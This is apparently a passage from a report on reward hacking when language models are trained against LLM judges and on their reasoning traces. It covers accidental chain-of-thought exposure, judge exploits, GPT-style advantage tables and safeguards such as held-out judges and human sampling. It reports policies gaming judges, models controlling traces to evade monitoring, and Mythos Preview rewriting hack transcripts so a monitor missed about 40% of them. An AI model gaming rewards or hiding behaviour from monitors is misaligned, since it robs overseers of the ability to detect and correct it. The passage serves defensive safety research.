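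Anthropic has a similar policy but reported two exceptions for Claude Mythos Preview. Filters with access to reasoning traces selected some of the supervised training data. A technical error also gave reward code access to traces in about 8% of reinforcement learning episodes. These episodes involved computer use, office work and a small set of science and engineering tasks. In some cases the reward code included preference models, which score responses much as a judge does. Anthropic doesn't know how much the error changed the model's reasoning. The same error affected Claude Opus 4.6 and Sonnet 4.6.

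Redwood Research's *Anthropic repeatedly accidentally trained against the CoT, demonstrating inadequate processes* lists two other cases. A separate error exposed a much smaller number of Opus 4.6 traces, mostly near the end of training. Graders could also see Opus 4's traces, apparently because Anthropic hadn't decided whether to avoid this. According to Webull, a trading platform that summarized a later Anthropic report, traces leaked into the reward in at least 2.7% of episodes for Claude Fable 5 and Mythos 5, and new controls are meant to bring this below 0.1%.

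Redwood Research proposes reading 100 random inputs to the reward function. If 8% of episodes expose the trace, there is about a 0.02% chance that all 100 look clean, so this check would almost certainly have found the larger error. It would have had only about a 1% chance of finding an error that affects one episode in 10,000. A second proposal, which can run automatically at scale, is to change only the trace and check whether the reward changes.

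Newer models also have more control over what they write in their traces. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) reports that Astra controls its trace better than GPT-5.6 Sol and is harder to monitor. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Fable 5.1 and Mythos 5.1 reports that Mythos 5.1 is among the best at controlling its trace of the models Anthropic has tested. This control may come from greater general capability, so these results don't prove that training on traces caused it. But a policy with this control can satisfy a judge more easily by changing what its trace says than by reasoning better.

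These policies conflict with the training methods that reward a model for its reasoning. One compromise is to grade only a solution written after the private trace, much as a proof grader scores the finished proof. It is uncertain whether this keeps the trace free of training pressure. One researcher quoted by Redwood Research guesses that Anthropic's models don't separate the two kinds of text sharply, so training on the visible response also changes the private reasoning.

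### Safeguards

A held-out judge, which plays no part in training, can reveal an exploit, as the gold judge did when its ratings collapsed. It fails when it shares the training judge's weaknesses. GPT-4.1 failed, but it and gpt-oss-120b both come from OpenAI. Liu and colleagues didn't try a judge from a different developer, so it's unclear whether one would help. They recommend using several judges and updating them against new exploits, but didn't test that either.

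Developers also have to avoid optimizing against the held-out judge. Anthropic had Mythos Preview rewrite transcripts of reward hacks to make them harder for its monitor to detect. After one attempt, the monitor still flagged every tested hack often enough to raise a severe alert. When the model could make up to 50 attempts and read the monitor's reasoning between rounds, about 40% of the hacks escaped that alert. Training on the held-out judge's scores gives a policy the same kind of feedback, and repeatedly adjusting training to improve those scores gives it a weaker form. Anthropic therefore keeps its outermost monitoring out of both training and the development of fixes. When that monitoring finds a problem, the company builds a separate test for it and draws the corrective training data from a third source.

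**Human checks.** Reading the responses exposed the failure that two strong judges had missed. If 5% of responses contain an exploit that a reader would recognize, a random sample of 60 has a 95% chance of including at least one. Sampling every 100 steps of a 1,200-step run means reading 720 responses, which costs little compared with the training. These checks work best on blatant exploits. People in the VAIR study were close to chance at noticing a missing step, so a policy that learns to skip inconvenient steps could pass many of the checks.

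**Verifiable rewards in the mix.** Liu and colleagues' policies had no answer check to restrain them, so the evidence here is indirect. SP3F, HIPPO and TraceLift all kept a check and all improved accuracy in their developers' main experiments. How much protection it gives depends on how the developer combines it with the judge's score. Suppose the judge gives ordinary traces 0.5 and a trace that exploits it 1, and a right answer is worth 1. In a GRPO group of four, the exploiting trace gets these advantages:

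| Group | Judge's score always added | Judge's score added only for right answers |
|---|---|---|
| Two right answers, exploit on a wrong one | −0.30 | −1.00 |
| All four wrong | +1.73 | 0 |
| All four right | +1.73 | +1.73 |

Adding the judge's score only when the answer is right, as HIPPO does, removes the reward for exploits that replace the solution, but not for exploiting text attached to a right answer. In Teach-to-Reason, nearly all the benefit of comparison came from groups in which the answer check can't separate the traces. A judge reward therefore helps most in cases where the answer check offers little protection against exploits.

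Gao and colleagues' curves imply that a developer should stop training when true quality peaks. Their scaling laws can predict how high that peak will be from the size of the reward model, but only after someone has measured enough gold scores to fit them. A penalty for moving away from the original policy does not replace early stopping. In their experiments, the penalty had the same effect on the gold score as stopping earlier, though they warn that this may depend on the training settings. Liu and colleagues tried four strengths of this penalty with the 14B judge that didn't reason, and the policies exploited the judge at every strength.

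Stopping training when a held-out rating fell would have limited the damage from the judges that didn't reason. With the 4B and 8B reasoning judges, the gold rating never fell. The only visible warning was that it suddenly began to rise faster after 700 to 1,000 steps, which a developer could easily have mistaken for a breakthrough. A sharp rise in a judge's ratings is therefore as good a reason as a fall to pause training and read the responses.
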